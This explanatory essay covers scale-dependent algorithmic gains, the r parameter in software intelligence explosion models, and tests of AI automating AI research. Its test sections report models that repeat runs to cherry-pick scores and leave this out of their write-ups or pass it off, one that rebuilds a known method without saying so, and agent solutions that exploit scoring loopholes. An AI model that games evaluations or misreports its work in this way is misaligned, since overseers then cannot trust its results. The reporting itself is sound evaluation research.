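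Such an algorithm might stay hidden because it would look useless in small experiments. Suppose a new method wastes a tenth of the compute at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain is 0.9, but the gain grows by half with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP it would be about 10. A lab that tested the method at 10¹⁶, 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ FLOP would measure gains of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The lab could see the gain rising, but it would have to keep pursuing a method that had lost every comparison. Testing it at 10²⁰ FLOP, where it is clearly better, takes as much compute as a hundred tests at 10¹⁸.

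A real example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer's attention layers need. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, explains that researchers first tested it in 2019, mainly on small models that had memory to spare, so its benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew. In his team's tests on a small version of GPT-2, it saved no training compute, while three improvements that work at any size together reduced training compute by a factor of about 3.5. He contrasts this with gains of 10 to 50 times for the transformer at large scale. However, his team decided which inventions depend on scale partly by reading the literature, and did not test them at several model sizes.

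More compute allows more experiments and also makes some ideas easier to notice. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, if nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a terrible version would stand out, because it might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a good version. A researcher would need less skill to see that the idea was worth pursuing. On this view, limited hardware was part of the reason new ideas arrived slowly before 2012.

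Past progress is also a poor guide to how many better methods remain, because each increase in scale may make useful a new set of methods that were worthless before. Running short of ideas at one scale would therefore be weak evidence that few remain at the next. But only people with enough computing power can take advantage of this. Someone limited to small experiments might have many good ideas and no way of recognizing them.

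According to Josephson, Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress at Forethought, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress has not slowed even though only a few organizations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use hundreds of the most powerful chips, far more than most university groups have. An experiment of that size may be enough to show how a gain grows with scale.

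### Progress with the computers held fixed

How much this matters depends on what happens if AI systems take over the search for better methods. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, consider a feedback loop in which better software produces better AI researchers, who improve the software again without waiting for new chips. In many models of this loop, the outcome depends on a number called r:

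r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research effort

If r is 1.2, each doubling of research effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers, so each round of improvement is larger than the last. If r is 0.9, each round is smaller than the last and the process fades.

Scale-dependent improvements make r look higher than it would be in such a loop. In an illustration by Davidson from November 2026, an invention saves a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it, but 4 after training compute has grown a thousandfold. People who measure progress after that growth will count a factor of 4, although the invention would have saved only 1.1 if compute had stayed fixed.

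Forethought calculates, apparently from an earlier version of the figures by Gundlach and colleagues, that training efficiency improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as compute grew, but only 155-fold at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP. Efficiency therefore doubled about every 7 months with growing compute and every 13 months with fixed compute. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from replacing LSTMs with transformers, so without that change the doubling time at fixed compute would be far longer.

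Davidson nevertheless guesses that the effect on r is small, because AI companies probably compare each model with one they made only months or a year before. Compute doesn't grow much in that time. He works through a case with made-up numbers:

1. A company trains its 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵.
2. With the 2025 methods, matching the 2026 model would take 10²⁶ FLOP. The new methods appear to save a factor of about 3.3.
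3. To take out the effect of scale, the company applies the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP.
4. With the 2025 methods, matching this smaller model would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At fixed compute, the saving is 2.5.

Davidson concludes that scale dependence counts against a software intelligence explosion but is probably not a significant drag. His own example leaves some room for doubt. In it, progress falls from 3.3 doublings to 2.5, a loss of about a quarter, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.91. A correction that size could change whether an explosion occurs if r is close to 1, but not if r is 3. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli puts the rate of efficiency progress "on the knife-edge", and a software-driven explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The companies have the data to settle the matter, and Davidson asks them to publish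 it.

The correction deals with how much new methods save once somebody has them. It doesn't address whether people or AI systems would keep finding them at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips, which Eth and Davidson discuss as a separate objection to the feedback loop.

### A test of invention

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test of whether AI can invent training methods (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, a strong existing method to improve on. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips, enough to keep eight chips busy for about two weeks, and no internet access. The models had to come up with their own ideas, program them,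 run the experiments and decide what to try next.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when both methods were given about the same amount of training time, while Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure is 35% on a generous reading, but that doesn't account for how much slower its method made training. Sol's gain also seems to have come from copying earlier methods available to the model.

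Both models also overstated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores, which makes a useless method look good. If chance moves each run's score by about one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by about one and a half points. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeats.

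Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on the SDPO paper and showed signs of remembering its details. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several experiments went badly. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

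The failures of the models that knew about SDPO may be the most informative result, because they show that a good training method can look bad until someone gets the details right. Human researchers have probably abandoned some good methods for the same reason. If so, more remains to be found than the published record suggests, and finding it takes patience and many experiments.

Sol and Fable 5 could have succeeded with any new method whose gain was similar to SDPO's, but they didn't find one. Improvements of that size are evidently too rare for a capable programmer with two weeks of computing to be sure of finding one. A single task can't show much more than that. SDPO is a success that people chose to publish, and nobody knows how many human projects with the same budget failed. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would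 have done far worse.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a broader study, found the same shortage of new ideas. It examined 252 solutions that AI agents produced for AI research tasks, taking the best of three attempts by each model at each task. Most combined known techniques. After checking by hand, the researchers judged three solutions (1.2%) to be novel, while 16 (6.3%) exploited loopholes in the scoring. The three novel solutions came from GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and LongCat-2.0, not from the stronger GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7. Each was based on a new way of looking at the task and used no new technical components. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise lists creativity and judgment among the abilities that agents currently lack.

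Yet AI found a new way to multiply matrices in the same month as Epoch AI's report, so a general lack of creativity can't be the whole explanation. In mathematics, a model can test an argument with a proof checker, which takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but a training method can be tested only through training runs, whose results vary by chance. If the method's benefit depends on scale, those runs also have to be large.
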